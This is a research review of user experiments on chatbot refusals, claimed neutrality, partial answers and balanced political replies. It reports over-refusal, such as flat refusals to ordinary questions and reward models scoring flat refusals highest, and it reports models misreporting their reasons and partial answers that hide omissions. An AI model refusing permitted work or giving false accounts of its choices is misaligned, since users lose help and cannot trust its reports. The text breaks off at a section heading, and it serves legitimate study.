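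Silver and Shaw conclude that people don't distrust a speaker for avoiding conflict when the silence seems genuine. Experiment 6b supports this well. Experiment 6a gives weaker support, because trust in the retiring judge was still below the midpoint of the scale and there was no openly opposed judge for comparison. Silver and Shaw estimate that participants' guesses about the two judges' views account for 0.17 points of the 0.67-point difference between the judges, so most of the difference must have another source. Some participants may have felt that the candidate was hiding something without being sure what.

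### Judging other people's neutrality

In *Indifferent or Impartial?*, Rachel Ruttan, Katherine DeCelles and Gabrielle Adams studied people who say they are neutral, which is slightly different from declining to say what they think. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports that across 11 studies, participants judged neutral people about as immoral as people who disagreed with them. Participants sometimes rated neutral people as less honest. They gave a neutral author of a social media post about affirmative action 4.14 out of 7 for honesty, and an author who disagreed with them 4.64.

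Many people choose to appear neutral. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral*, an article from Ruttan and DeCelles's business school, 59% of participants said they would claim to be neutral if affirmative action came up at work, though only 23% were privately neutral. Most of about 100 public relations professionals would advise a client to stay neutral in a media interview about safe injection sites, where people can use illegal drugs under supervision. If professional advisers misjudge how neutrality comes across, a company writing rules for its chatbot could make the same mistake.

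People also explain their own neutrality more kindly than other people's. In one study, 400 people recalled a time when they or someone else had claimed to be neutral. They were more likely to attribute their own neutrality to being undecided and other people's to strategy. Those describing themselves rated how convincing they had been at 5.02 out of 7, while those describing someone else rated how genuine that person's neutrality was at 4.05 out of 7. Ruttan explains that people know their own thoughts but have to guess what a neutral person really thinks.

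Ruttan and colleagues found less evidence that listeners assume a hidden opposing view. In most of their studies, participants on average thought that a neutral person's private view was close to neutral, and the moral penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for these guesses. Listeners could still suspect that a neutral person is hiding a view without knowing which way it leans. Silver and Shaw usually told participants what the audience believed, which gave participants a reason to guess in a particular direction.

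A neutral person can also seem not to care. Kelly reports that in a study about a holiday dinner, participants saw a neutral guest as both more strategic and more apathetic than guests who took a side. When the researchers tested each explanation separately, perceived apathy accounted for part of the moral penalty and perceived strategy for none of it. The result for strategy changed when they tested all the explanations together, so it's unclear from this study how much strategy matters.

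Another study gives clearer evidence that motives matter. Participants read about a colleague who was for, against or neutral on affirmative action or vaccine mandates. With no further information, they rated the neutral colleague as more moral than one who disagreed with them. This advantage disappeared if they also read that the colleague wanted to impress coworkers and the boss.

How people judge neutrality also depends on the topic. Participants thought an acquaintance who stayed neutral on whether online courses are a good idea was about as moral as one who agreed with them. They rated the neutral acquaintance lower when the topic was affirmative action, and were more likely to think that the person feared the consequences of speaking up. An assistant probably risks little by staying neutral on a minor question, such as which pizza topping is best.

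### Opting out of the conversation

According to Rotman Insights Hub, participants rated opting out of a contentious conversation altogether as morally on a par with agreeing with them. The detailed results support this. In a study about a colleague's view on immigration, participants gave these average ratings out of 7:

| What the colleague does | Moral | Trustworthy | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
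| Agrees with the participant | 5.74 | 5.71 | 6.02 |
| Opts out | 5.48 | 5.44 | 5.87 |
| Disagrees with the participant | 4.57 | 4.50 | 5.24 |
| Claims to be neutral, with no reason | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.58 |

Participants also preferred the colleague who opted out to the neutral colleague in five versions where the neutral colleague gave a reason, such as seeing both sides or lacking information. They guessed almost the same private view for the colleague who opted out as for the one who claimed neutrality without a reason, so their preference didn't come from thinking that the one who opted out had less to hide. More likely, they preferred opting out because "I'm neutral" is a claim about one's beliefs that may be false, while someone who opts out makes no such claim.

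This seems to conflict with Silver and Shaw's results. Their acquaintance who would "rather not take sides" also seems to have opted out, but earned less trust than one who disagreed openly. The difference in setting may explain this. Many people think it polite to avoid politics at work, and according to Rotman Insights Hub, opting out may be appropriate only in settings such as the workplace. Silver and Shaw's acquaintance was at a social gathering where the whole group was discussing gun control and mostly agreed, so silence would have stood out more. Opting out can therefore work better than claiming neutrality, but a speaker can't count on it.

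### Withholding and dodging

People also penalise silence about personal matters. Silver and Shaw cite research by John, Barasz and Norton (2016) on people who choose not to answer questions about unsavoury behaviour, such as illegal drug use. Others find these people less attractive as dates and employees because deliberately hiding the past seems untrustworthy. *Secret disclosure and social relationships in groups* notes in its review of earlier work that withholding personal information can reduce closeness and trust. Users may expect less openness from a chatbot than from a friend or partner, so these findings apply less directly to AI than the political findings do.

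Silence can also seem unfair when only one side has disclosed something. In a money-sharing game in *Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced when partisanship can be falsified*, some partners learned a participant's political party and then withheld their own. One Democrat felt slighted and shared little money. Another assumed the partner was a Republican who expected to be punished for it, and said they would have sent half the money if the partner had revealed either party. These comments show that some people reason this way, but not how many.

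A speaker can try to avoid suspicion by hiding that they aren't answering. Silver and Shaw contrast open refusals with dodging, studied by Rogers and Norton (2011), in which the speaker answers a related question instead of the one asked. A listener who doesn't notice the switch has no reason to wonder what the speaker is concealing. A partial answer from an AI model can work the same way. It may protect trust for a while, but only because the user doesn't know the model has held something back.

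### People who prize neutrality

Some people admire neutrality. In Emory Business' *Expert Insight*, researcher Laura Wallace describes a scale she and her colleagues developed to measure this preference. One item reads, "There is something noble about remaining in the middle about controversial topics." High scorers tend to think better of people with neutral opinions. They are also more persuaded by information labelled neutral than by the same information labelled extreme, and can end up with a more extreme opinion as a result.

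An average trust rating may hide opposite reactions to the same non-answer. If Wallace's finding applies to chatbots, people who prize neutrality would welcome a balanced survey of views, but they might also be the easiest to sway with a slanted one.

### Whether this carries over to AI

In the studies by Silver and Shaw and by Ruttan and colleagues, people judged other people. To apply the results to an AI model, we need to check whether each step of the reasoning still makes sense when the speaker is a machine.

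To read a non-answer as concealment, a user has to see some advantage in the model's silence. A model has no election to win or career to protect, so it is more like a retiring judge than one seeking re-election. Its developer, however, has customers and regulators, and a user may treat the model as the company's spokesperson. A refusal that cites company policy could reinforce this, because the user learns that someone at the company decided the model shouldn't answer. Developers do have these incentives, but the claim that users think about them when they read a refusal is a further inference from the studies of people.

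The model must also have some indication of which view would be unwelcome. Timoneda did test this with AI and found that the systems picked up users' politics from conversations about abortion. A user who has spent several messages defending abortion rights and then gets "I can't take sides" could reason as the new employee's colleagues did. She might be more suspicious if the assistant had readily agreed with her on other subjects, and she might feel slighted that it won't share its view when she has shared hers.

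A user who hasn't revealed a view has less basis for guessing which view the model is hiding. Silver and Shaw suspect that mixed or undecided audiences would still sense concealment but struggle to say which view the speaker was hiding. The user might instead rely on the company's reputation, as participants may have done with the team owner, and interpret a refusal from Grok differently from the same refusal by Claude.

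To suspect concealment, a user must also think that the model has a view. OpenAI approves the reply "I don't have any opinions on that", which would remove the suspicion if users believed it, as the businesswoman's private remark to her husband did. But her remark was convincing partly because she had no audience to impress, whereas the model would be speaking to the person who suspects it. Users may also find the reply hard to believe if the model has just given its opinion on pineapple pizza. If they do believe it, they may think the model less competent, as participants did with the acquaintance who claimed not to know.

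Anthropic allows Claude to acknowledge that it has a view and politely decline to share it. This reply resembles opting out in that it makes no false claim of neutrality. None of the speakers who declined in Silver and Shaw's experiments admitted to having a view, so the results don't show how listeners would react to a speaker who did. Ruttan and colleagues tested reactions to a coworker who claimed to be neutral on a harassment complaint to avoid being judged for their true opinion. Participants rated this coworker as less moral than one who said they lacked information. But the coworker who claimed neutrality was protecting themselves, whereas Claude would be citing a duty to serve people of all political views.

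Silver and Shaw suspect that people may forgive silence from judges, senior officials and journalists, whose roles require neutrality. Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a judge or civil servant relies on the same idea. But in Experiment 1a, the judge prompted stronger guesses about a hidden view than the other two speakers did. The experiment didn't measure trust, so participants may have made those guesses without thinking less of him. An assistant would also have trouble using a neutral role to excuse its silence if users found that it gave its view to some people and not others.

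Loss of trust is the hardest part to extend to AI models. Zheng and colleagues measured how users react when a model holds back, but a low rating may mean only that the user didn't get what they asked for. To test directly whether users think the model is concealing a view, researchers could give the same non-answer on abortion to users who had stated opposite views, and then ask what they think the model really believes and how much they trust it. If supporters of abortion rights guessed that the model was against abortion and opponents guessed that it was in favour, they would be interpreting its silence the way Silver and Shaw's participants interpreted the judge's.

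## What refusals and their wording do to satisfaction and trust

Users tend to be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with a refusal, even when they have doubts about the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in an experiment with 599 adults in the United States, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They left out politics and religion, and their AI system refused because it supposedly lacked good information, so the results apply only indirectly to a model that won't give its view on abortion. The experiment measured both how people rate a refusal and what they think of the system afterwards, and the results were quite different.

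### True answers, false answers and refusals

Each participant rated replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing them, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them in advance. Every question had a true answer, a false answer and a refusal, and each participant saw only one of these. When the question was whether lawyers can lie for a client, the true answer was that they can't, and the false one was that they can sometimes bend the truth. Participants learned only at the end that some of the answers were false.

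One group got no refusals, two groups got two each, and two groups got four. The other replies were half true and half false. The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." For one group at each frequency, the refusal also gave a reason, which was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These are the average satisfaction ratings out of 5:

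| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants could partly tell the true answers from the false ones. On a separate five-point scale for accuracy, they rated the true answers about 3.9 and the false ones about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that people may value a definite answer for its own sake.

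This doesn't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be false. A score of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the false answers might be right. They also never had to choose between an answer to a question and a refusal to answer it. At the end of the session, they were neutral on average about whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none.

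Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how much a wrong answer harms the user. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study of an AI-generated persona that made up answers to 52% of the unanswerable questions people asked it. In more than half of those cases, users accepted the wrong answer.

In this experiment, even a guess that was certain to be wrong would earn about 3 points, roughly one point more than the best-received refusal. This suggests that training a model only to satisfy users, based on human ratings like these, would teach it to guess rather than refuse when unsure, as Nahar and colleagues warn.

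### When a reason helps

When two of 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant, so the frequency of refusals seemed to affect how much a reason helped. Without a reason, participants disliked rare and frequent refusals about equally.

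Nahar and colleagues suggest that a reason can excuse an occasional refusal but can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. But participants who got four refusals also saw each of the two reasons twice, in almost the same words, and a reason may be less convincing the second time. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the number of refusals and the repetition of reasons increased together. A model that gives a different, specific reason each time might do better.

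Reasons did have one benefit that didn't clearly depend on frequency. After the session, participants rated how far they saw AI refusals in general as frustrating, unreliable or a sign of failure. Those who had received reasons were less negative, by about 0.3 points out of 5. However, this measure was exploratory and did not cover the particular system.

The reasons also didn't have to be true to make people more satisfied. The researchers assigned them to questions in a fixed rotation, so people read that the model couldn't find information about swallowing gum when it had never searched for any. The two reasons raised satisfaction about equally. Models can also misreport their reasons in ordinary use, as in the earlier research, where they nearly always gave the question as the reason rather than their own limits. A developer who chose explanations by their satisfaction scores could therefore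 end up with convincing but false ones.

### What participants thought of the system

After the 18 replies, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items. Three concerned trust (whether it was trustworthy, believable and reliable), and the rest covered warmth, competence, usefulness and willingness to use it again. Refusals made no significant difference to the combined score. On a 5-point scale, the system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average for the systems that did, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.3.

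This is surprising because refusals clearly lowered the average satisfaction per reply, from 3.38 in the group with no refusals to about 2.9 (calculated from the table) in the group with four unexplained refusals. Participants seem not to have based their overall opinion on a simple average of their ratings. Nahar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which systems that withheld uncertain predictions seemed as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

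However, the result doesn't isolate trust, because the 13 items were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score and didn't report how trust alone differed between groups. A participant might have found a refusing system more honest but less useful, and the combined score would hide this. The session also took only about 17 minutes, and participants had no real need for the answers.

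Before the session, participants answered questions about their need for cognitive closure, which is a preference for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. Those with a high need rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that refused. Those with a low need rated it 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points higher for accuracy than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. The users who most favour a system that always answers may therefore be the ones it is most likely to mislead. But they didn't dislike individual refusals more than others did, so a developer couldn't identify them from their ratings of single replies.

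### Whether refusing makes other answers more credible

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users trust a system's answers more when it declines other questions, as they might if declining made it seem more careful. Participants thought the answers were about equally accurate and confident whether or not the system had refused other questions.

Half of the answers were false in every group, so the systems that refused were no more accurate when they did answer. Participants could often spot the false answers, which gave them evidence against trusting those systems more. The experiment shows that refusals alone don't make a system look more reliable, but people might still come to trust a system that refuses if its remaining answers are better.

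Doubt expressed in an answer seems to affect trust more than a refusal to answer a different question. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered users' confidence in a model's answers and made them rely on it less. Users can connect such a warning to a particular answer, whereas a refusal to answer a question about gum gives them no reason to doubt or believe an answer about lawyers.

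### Reasons, redirections and partial answers

Bare refusals also did worst in earlier research that Zheng and colleagues drew on for their categories. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial (baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated) in two studies, one about a model's technical limitations and the other about policies that restrict what it may say. Participants found the baseline denials, which were brief and gave no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

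Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants rate 3,840 replies. Each participant used four chatbots and asked each one two questions, one with an innocent motive and one with a malicious motive that the researchers had assigned. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. Each chatbot answered one question in full and held back on the other. These are the average ratings out of 7, calculated from the effects the paper reports:

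| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Giving a reason improved every rating compared with a flat refusal, transparency most of all. Redirection did about as well as giving a reason on satisfaction but worse on transparency, perhaps because it didn't tell the user why the chatbot had declined. The partial answer came closest to a full one, cutting the loss of satisfaction caused by a flat refusal by more than half.

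The questions probably made refusals look worse than they would in practice. They were meant to sound neutral, and many were ordinary, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A chatbot that flatly refuses to discuss a balanced diet seems broken, even to someone pretending to write a misleading advertisement. The questions also favoured partial answers, because a general answer gives the user most of what they need. Partial answers might do less well when a request depends on one specific detail.

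The assigned motive made little difference to the ratings overall. Even in ratings of how ethically appropriate a reply was, the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation and the motive less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that what a model does shapes people's views of what it should do. However, people who were only pretending to have a bad motive had little reason to object when the chatbot helped them, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check whether participants stayed in role.

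Motive did matter for partial answers, which scored about 0.8 points below full answers on satisfaction when the motive was innocent and about 2 points below when it was malicious. In both cases, they were still the best-liked way of holding back.

Participants were also more satisfied with replies that they thought matched their expectations about what information the chatbot should share, and this was the strongest predictor of satisfaction. But they gave both ratings at the same time, and being pleased with a reply may have made them more likely to say they had expected it. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that changing expectations in advance would make a refusal more acceptable.

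### The honesty problem with partial answers

Participants found the partial answer slightly more transparent than the explained refusal, although the chatbot admitted to holding something back only in the explained refusal. The partial answer was vague by design, and Zheng and colleagues asked participants how open the chatbot *seemed* about its decision on what to disclose, so the chatbot could score well by hiding that it had made a decision.

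Many participants probably didn't notice how much the partial answer left out. They rated its compliance with the request only 1.3 points below the full answer's, compared with 3.1 points below for the redirection and 4.2 for the flat refusal. Some of the partial answer's high rating may be deserved, since general information can be useful. But part of it may come from a false impression that the user received everything the model was willing to give.

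An omission matters when the user acts on the reply. Someone who gets a vague answer about a drug interaction may think there is nothing more to know. If users later discover the omission, they may also start to doubt answers that were complete. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, because participants rated each reply immediately and never found out what it had left out.

The model could fix this by giving the same general information and adding that it has left something out. This would fit Anthropic's rule that Claude should say so when it helps with only part of a task. The disclosure might make users less satisfied, because it draws attention to the gap, but it might also please people who dislike unexplained vagueness. None of the five strategies combined a partial answer with a disclosure, so the study can't show how much of the partial answer's advantage would remain if the model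 added one.

### What models do and what reward models prefer

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often models give partial answers, the strategy users liked best. They asked nine models the harmless-sounding questions and 440 others that sound harmful but can be innocent in context. The models gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used flat refusals the most, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect.

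These models are now old, and newer ones may give partial answers more often, since OpenAI has moved to "safe completion".

To see whether training could explain the pattern, the researchers had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five kinds of reply. These six models often scored the partial answer lowest of the four ways of holding back. When the user had a malicious motive, several gave the highest score to the flat refusal, which participants had liked least. A model trained on those scores would learn to refuse flatly in such cases.

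The evidence is less clear for innocent requests. Zheng and colleagues also report that the reward models tended to favour full and partial answers to harmless-sounding questions asked without a malicious motive. The models' rankings also differed from one another, and two models ranked full answers to the harmful-sounding questions first whatever the motive. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious, so the mismatch between reward models and users is strongest where a developer might have good reason to overrule users' preferences.

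This also helps explain why models refuse when people dislike refusals so much. Training a model on satisfaction ratings like those in both experiments would push it towards answering everything. Reward models can push the other way because developers also train them on judgements about safety, often from raters told to put safety first.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

In both experiments, the researchers chose the questions. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, instead used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts, see replies from two models, and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons, each with a single prompt and two replies.

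Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted the rest. Ethical refusals cite or imply concerns about safety, law or appropriateness, while technical refusals cite a lack of ability or information. A reply that raises either kind of concern but still attempts the task counts as a disclaimer. The results were:

| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
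| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals beat ordinary answers only 4% of the time, and technical refusals 13%. Pasch argues that people treat chatbots partly as social partners and may take an ethical refusal, such as "That request is inappropriate", as a judgement of their intentions. A technical refusal, such as "I don't have access to real-time data", only describes a limit of the system. If this is right, models often give the kind of reason users like least, since ethical reasons were the most common in Li and colleagues' study of harmful prompts.

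The votes don't prove that moralising causes the larger penalty, because the two kinds of refusal usually follow different prompts. If someone asks for today's gold price, a model without live data can only refuse or make up a figure, so a refusal may well be the better reply. If someone asks for a crude joke, the other model may simply write one, so a refusal is more likely to lose. Pasch also classified refusals by reason, not tone, so a polite refusal on safety grounds and a lecture both count as ethical refusals.

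Users were more forgiving of ethical refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as when it involved illegal content. Detailed refusals that engaged with the user's request also did better than formulaic ones, which agrees with the experiments on wording. However, raters tend to favour longer replies, so some of the advantage may come from length alone.

Answers with an ethical disclaimer won slightly more often than ordinary answers, so people don't seem to mind a stated reservation if the model still attempts the task. Answers with a technical disclaimer did a little worse. This gives some hope that people would accept a partial answer that openly says what it leaves out, but the comparison is loose because an answer with a disclaimer may leave out very little.

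Chatbot Arena also makes an alternative answer more attractive than it is in everyday use, because voters see a refusal next to another model's reply. Most people who get a refusal see only that, and may not know that another assistant would have answered. Some Arena visitors come to test the models and may enter more provocative prompts than usual.

### Refusals during mental health conversations

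A refusal can matter much more to someone in distress than to someone comparing chatbots. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who use language models for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

Survey participants read descriptions of real refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. Across both groups, ratings averaged 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for days or longer. A refusal might hurt at first but later help, for instance by leading someone to a therapist.

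These figures are too uncertain to show whether refusals do more harm than good. The sample was small, opinions varied widely, and the long-term ratings were predictions rather than reports from users weeks later. The descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts, and the researchers acknowledge that these mostly recorded bad experiences.

The interviews help explain why the wording of one reply isn't enough to predict its effect. Tang and colleagues describe refusal as a process with five stages:

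1. The user forms expectations about what support the model can give.
2. Something in the conversation triggers a refusal.
3. The model words the refusal in a particular way.
4. It may refer the user to other help.
5. The user deals with the result, inside or outside the conversation.

The professionals warned that users may expect support that a model can't provide and then be disappointed. Both groups wanted developers to explain the limits early. They also recommended working out with users what they need before refusing, keeping a supportive tone, and suggesting help that suits the person's situation.

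An experiment with single replies can't test the effect of telling users early what the model will decline to do. An early explanation may be especially useful in a long, personal conversation, where a sudden refusal is more likely to feel like abandonment. The same refusal might cause little trouble for someone who knew the limits from the start.

### Satisfaction, trust and continued use

The two main experiments seem to conflict on whether refusals make people less willing to use a system again. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, willingness to use a chatbot again fell from 5.5 to 2.5 out of 7 after a flat refusal. Nahar and colleagues included a similar question in their overall rating and found no significant difference between groups.

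The difference in timing could explain much of this. Zheng and colleagues asked about future use immediately after each reply, and each chatbot gave a participant only two replies, so a refusal was at least half of what the participant had seen from that chatbot. Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 replies, of which at most four were refusals. A refusal may badly damage a first impression but do much less harm after a run of useful answers. The questions and scales also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

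Neither experiment recorded whether people returned to the chatbot. Someone may say they won't use a chatbot again and then open it the next morning because it's already on their phone. Another person may be satisfied with a system overall but use a competitor for the topics it refuses. Chatbot Arena comes closer to a real choice between systems, but each vote concerns one prompt rather than which assistant to keep using.

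The mental health survey adds another outcome, the user's wellbeing, which can differ from satisfaction and trust. A person may resent a refusal and still benefit from seeing a professional, or feel comforted by a reply that makes things worse. A developer that measures only satisfaction would miss both cases.

### From missing facts to withheld opinions

None of these studies isolates refusals to give an opinion on a contested question. Nahar and colleagues excluded polarising topics, and the other studies mainly concern safety, inability or mental health. Chatbot Arena users can ask about politics, but Pasch doesn't treat political opinions as a separate category.

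Declining to answer could reduce satisfaction less when the question asks for an opinion rather than a fact. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal often wants a particular answer, while someone who asks what happens if you swallow gum probably doesn't. A refusal might therefore satisfy the person asking about abortion at least as well as an answer they disagree with, though not as well as one they agree with.

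Trust could suffer more, however. A refusal to take sides on abortion might give users reason to think the system is hiding a view, while "I couldn't find enough information" about gum does not. The stable overall ratings in the gum-and-lawyers experiment therefore don't rule out a loss of trust when a model withholds an opinion.

Choosing which reason to give is also harder. Under Pasch's definitions, "I'm an AI and don't have opinions" would probably count as a technical refusal and "It wouldn't be appropriate for me to take sides" as an ethical one. If the results from Chatbot Arena carried over, users would prefer the first, and a developer who relied on their votes would choose it, even though it is the less honest reply if the model does have a leaning.

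How often people see refusals also depends on what they use the assistant for. Someone who mostly wants help with spreadsheets may see a political refusal once a month, and a good explanation might still make it easier to accept. Someone who discusses abortion every evening with a model as reticent as the version of Claude that Timoneda tested would see refusals far more often than the 22% rate that counted as frequent in the experiment. The same explanation could stop helping within a single conversation.

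## How users judge balanced answers and stated opinions

People who disagree about a political question can still approve of the same answer, and a short, balanced overview is the most likely to please both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, in which 7,434 Americans rated AI replies on 20 contested issues. But people gave their highest ratings to arguments for their own side, so an assistant could get even higher ratings by agreeing with each user.

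### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how readers react. Suppose a question divides people into two sides, and each side rates every possible reply. A reply drops out if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The replies that remain form the Pareto frontier, where the only way to gain approval from one side is to lose some from the other. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

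y* = the reply on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. The researchers call this reply the point of maximum equal approval.

To be neutral in this sense, an answer needs more than a small gap between the two sides' approval. A flat refusal might annoy both sides equally, but it wouldn't be neutral if both preferred a survey of the views. An argument for one side can be on the frontier, because no other answer pleases that side as much, but the gap will be large.

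The definition comes from the view that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, as it does in mediation. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everybody trusts than several that each serve one camp. They apply the definition to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They acknowledge that an answer can win approval without being true. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would push replies towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

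The researchers sorted participants into sides on each issue using a standard survey question, such as "Should abortion be legal?" They took ten prompts per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction, and collected eight replies to each, for a total of 200 prompts and 1,600 replies. Five of the eight were default answers from different companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, an argument for each side and a balanced overview that gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs, without choosing a side.

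Each participant read one reply on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" and six other statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), where 0.5 means neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

### Approval from each side

These are the average approval scores over all 20 issues:

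| Reply | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argument for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced survey | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

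The balanced survey of views came closest to maximum equal approval from both sides on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of reply came closest on more than 15%. Grok's default answers had an equally small average gap in approval between the sides, but both sides liked the balanced survey better.

The other four models' default answers pleased liberals more overall, but on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the default answers pleased conservatives more. On abortion, Grok's default answers pleased liberals more, whereas Timoneda found that Grok 4.3's verdicts favoured restrictions. The two studies used different versions of Grok and different prompts.

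On average, people approved of the survey of both sides about 8% less than of an argument for their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among people who thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases and 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". So a survey can disappoint people who wanted agreement on abortion, an issue where Anthropic wants Claude to hold back its opinion.

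Replies to charged prompts got lower approval than replies to neutral ones, especially when they were default answers. "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" is harder to answer well than a neutral question about the same policy, probably because the reply also has to address the accusation. Readers who share the premise may dislike a reply that challenges it, and others may dislike one that accepts it. A test that uses only neutral survey questions will therefore make models look better than they would in ordinary use. Participants also judged replies to questions they hadn't written, and the person who wrote a charged prompt might react more strongly.

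### Complaints about evasion

Participants also wrote down what they liked and disliked, and Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments on replies with very high or very low ratings. Balanced answers received very low ratings 4% of the time, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided arguments.

Some of the complaints were about evasion. The first figure in each cell is the share of very low ratings that came with the complaint. The figure in brackets is the complaint's approximate share of all ratings for that kind of reply, calculated from the reported percentages.

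| Complaint | Balanced survey | Default answer | One-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't answer the question | 18% (0.7%) | 15% (1.1%) | 10% (1.4%) |
| Generic or canned | 18% (0.7%) | 15% (1.1%) | 12% (1.7%) |
| Vague or confusing | 20% (0.8%) | 10% (0.7%) | 6% (0.8%) |
| False balance | 10% (0.4%) | 6% (0.4%) | 7% (1.0%) |

Over all ratings, the survey reply got fewer complaints about not answering the question than the other replies did, even though the first figures make it look the most evasive. This is because so few people strongly disliked it. The researchers sorted complaints only from people who gave very low ratings, so the figures don't cover milder frustration.

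The sorting is also rough. It identified complaints of one-sidedness in 45% of the very low ratings of balanced surveys, even though the surveys gave both sides equal space. Some of these readers may still have perceived bias. Stray and colleagues cite the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views think even-handed coverage is slanted against them.

Some participants wanted a verdict. One liked that Grok's answer on gun control stated its position immediately. Participants praised the answer for taking a reasoned position in 26% of very high ratings for one-sided arguments, 20% of those for default answers, and 9% of those for surveys. People who liked a survey more often praised its respectful tone (88%) or balance (66%).

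### Perceived slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied which party readers thought a reply favoured, rather than whether they approved of it. In 2025 they collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised replies from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction of the slant. Both saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. GPT's default answers also had the largest gap between the sides in Stray and colleagues' tests.

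Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. According to their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the replies expressed more ambivalence and users saw them as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. A simple instruction can therefore make a model seem less slanted, and the people most likely to welcome this are those who thought it was slanted against them. But the researchers measured interest in using the models, not actual use. An ambivalent reply also still discusses the question, so the result doesn't show that users would welcome refusals equally.

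The researchers warn that users can see political slant in objective, factual information. If a developer tried to remove all perceived slant, the model might soften facts that one party dislikes.

### Chatbots that agree, oppose or give both sides

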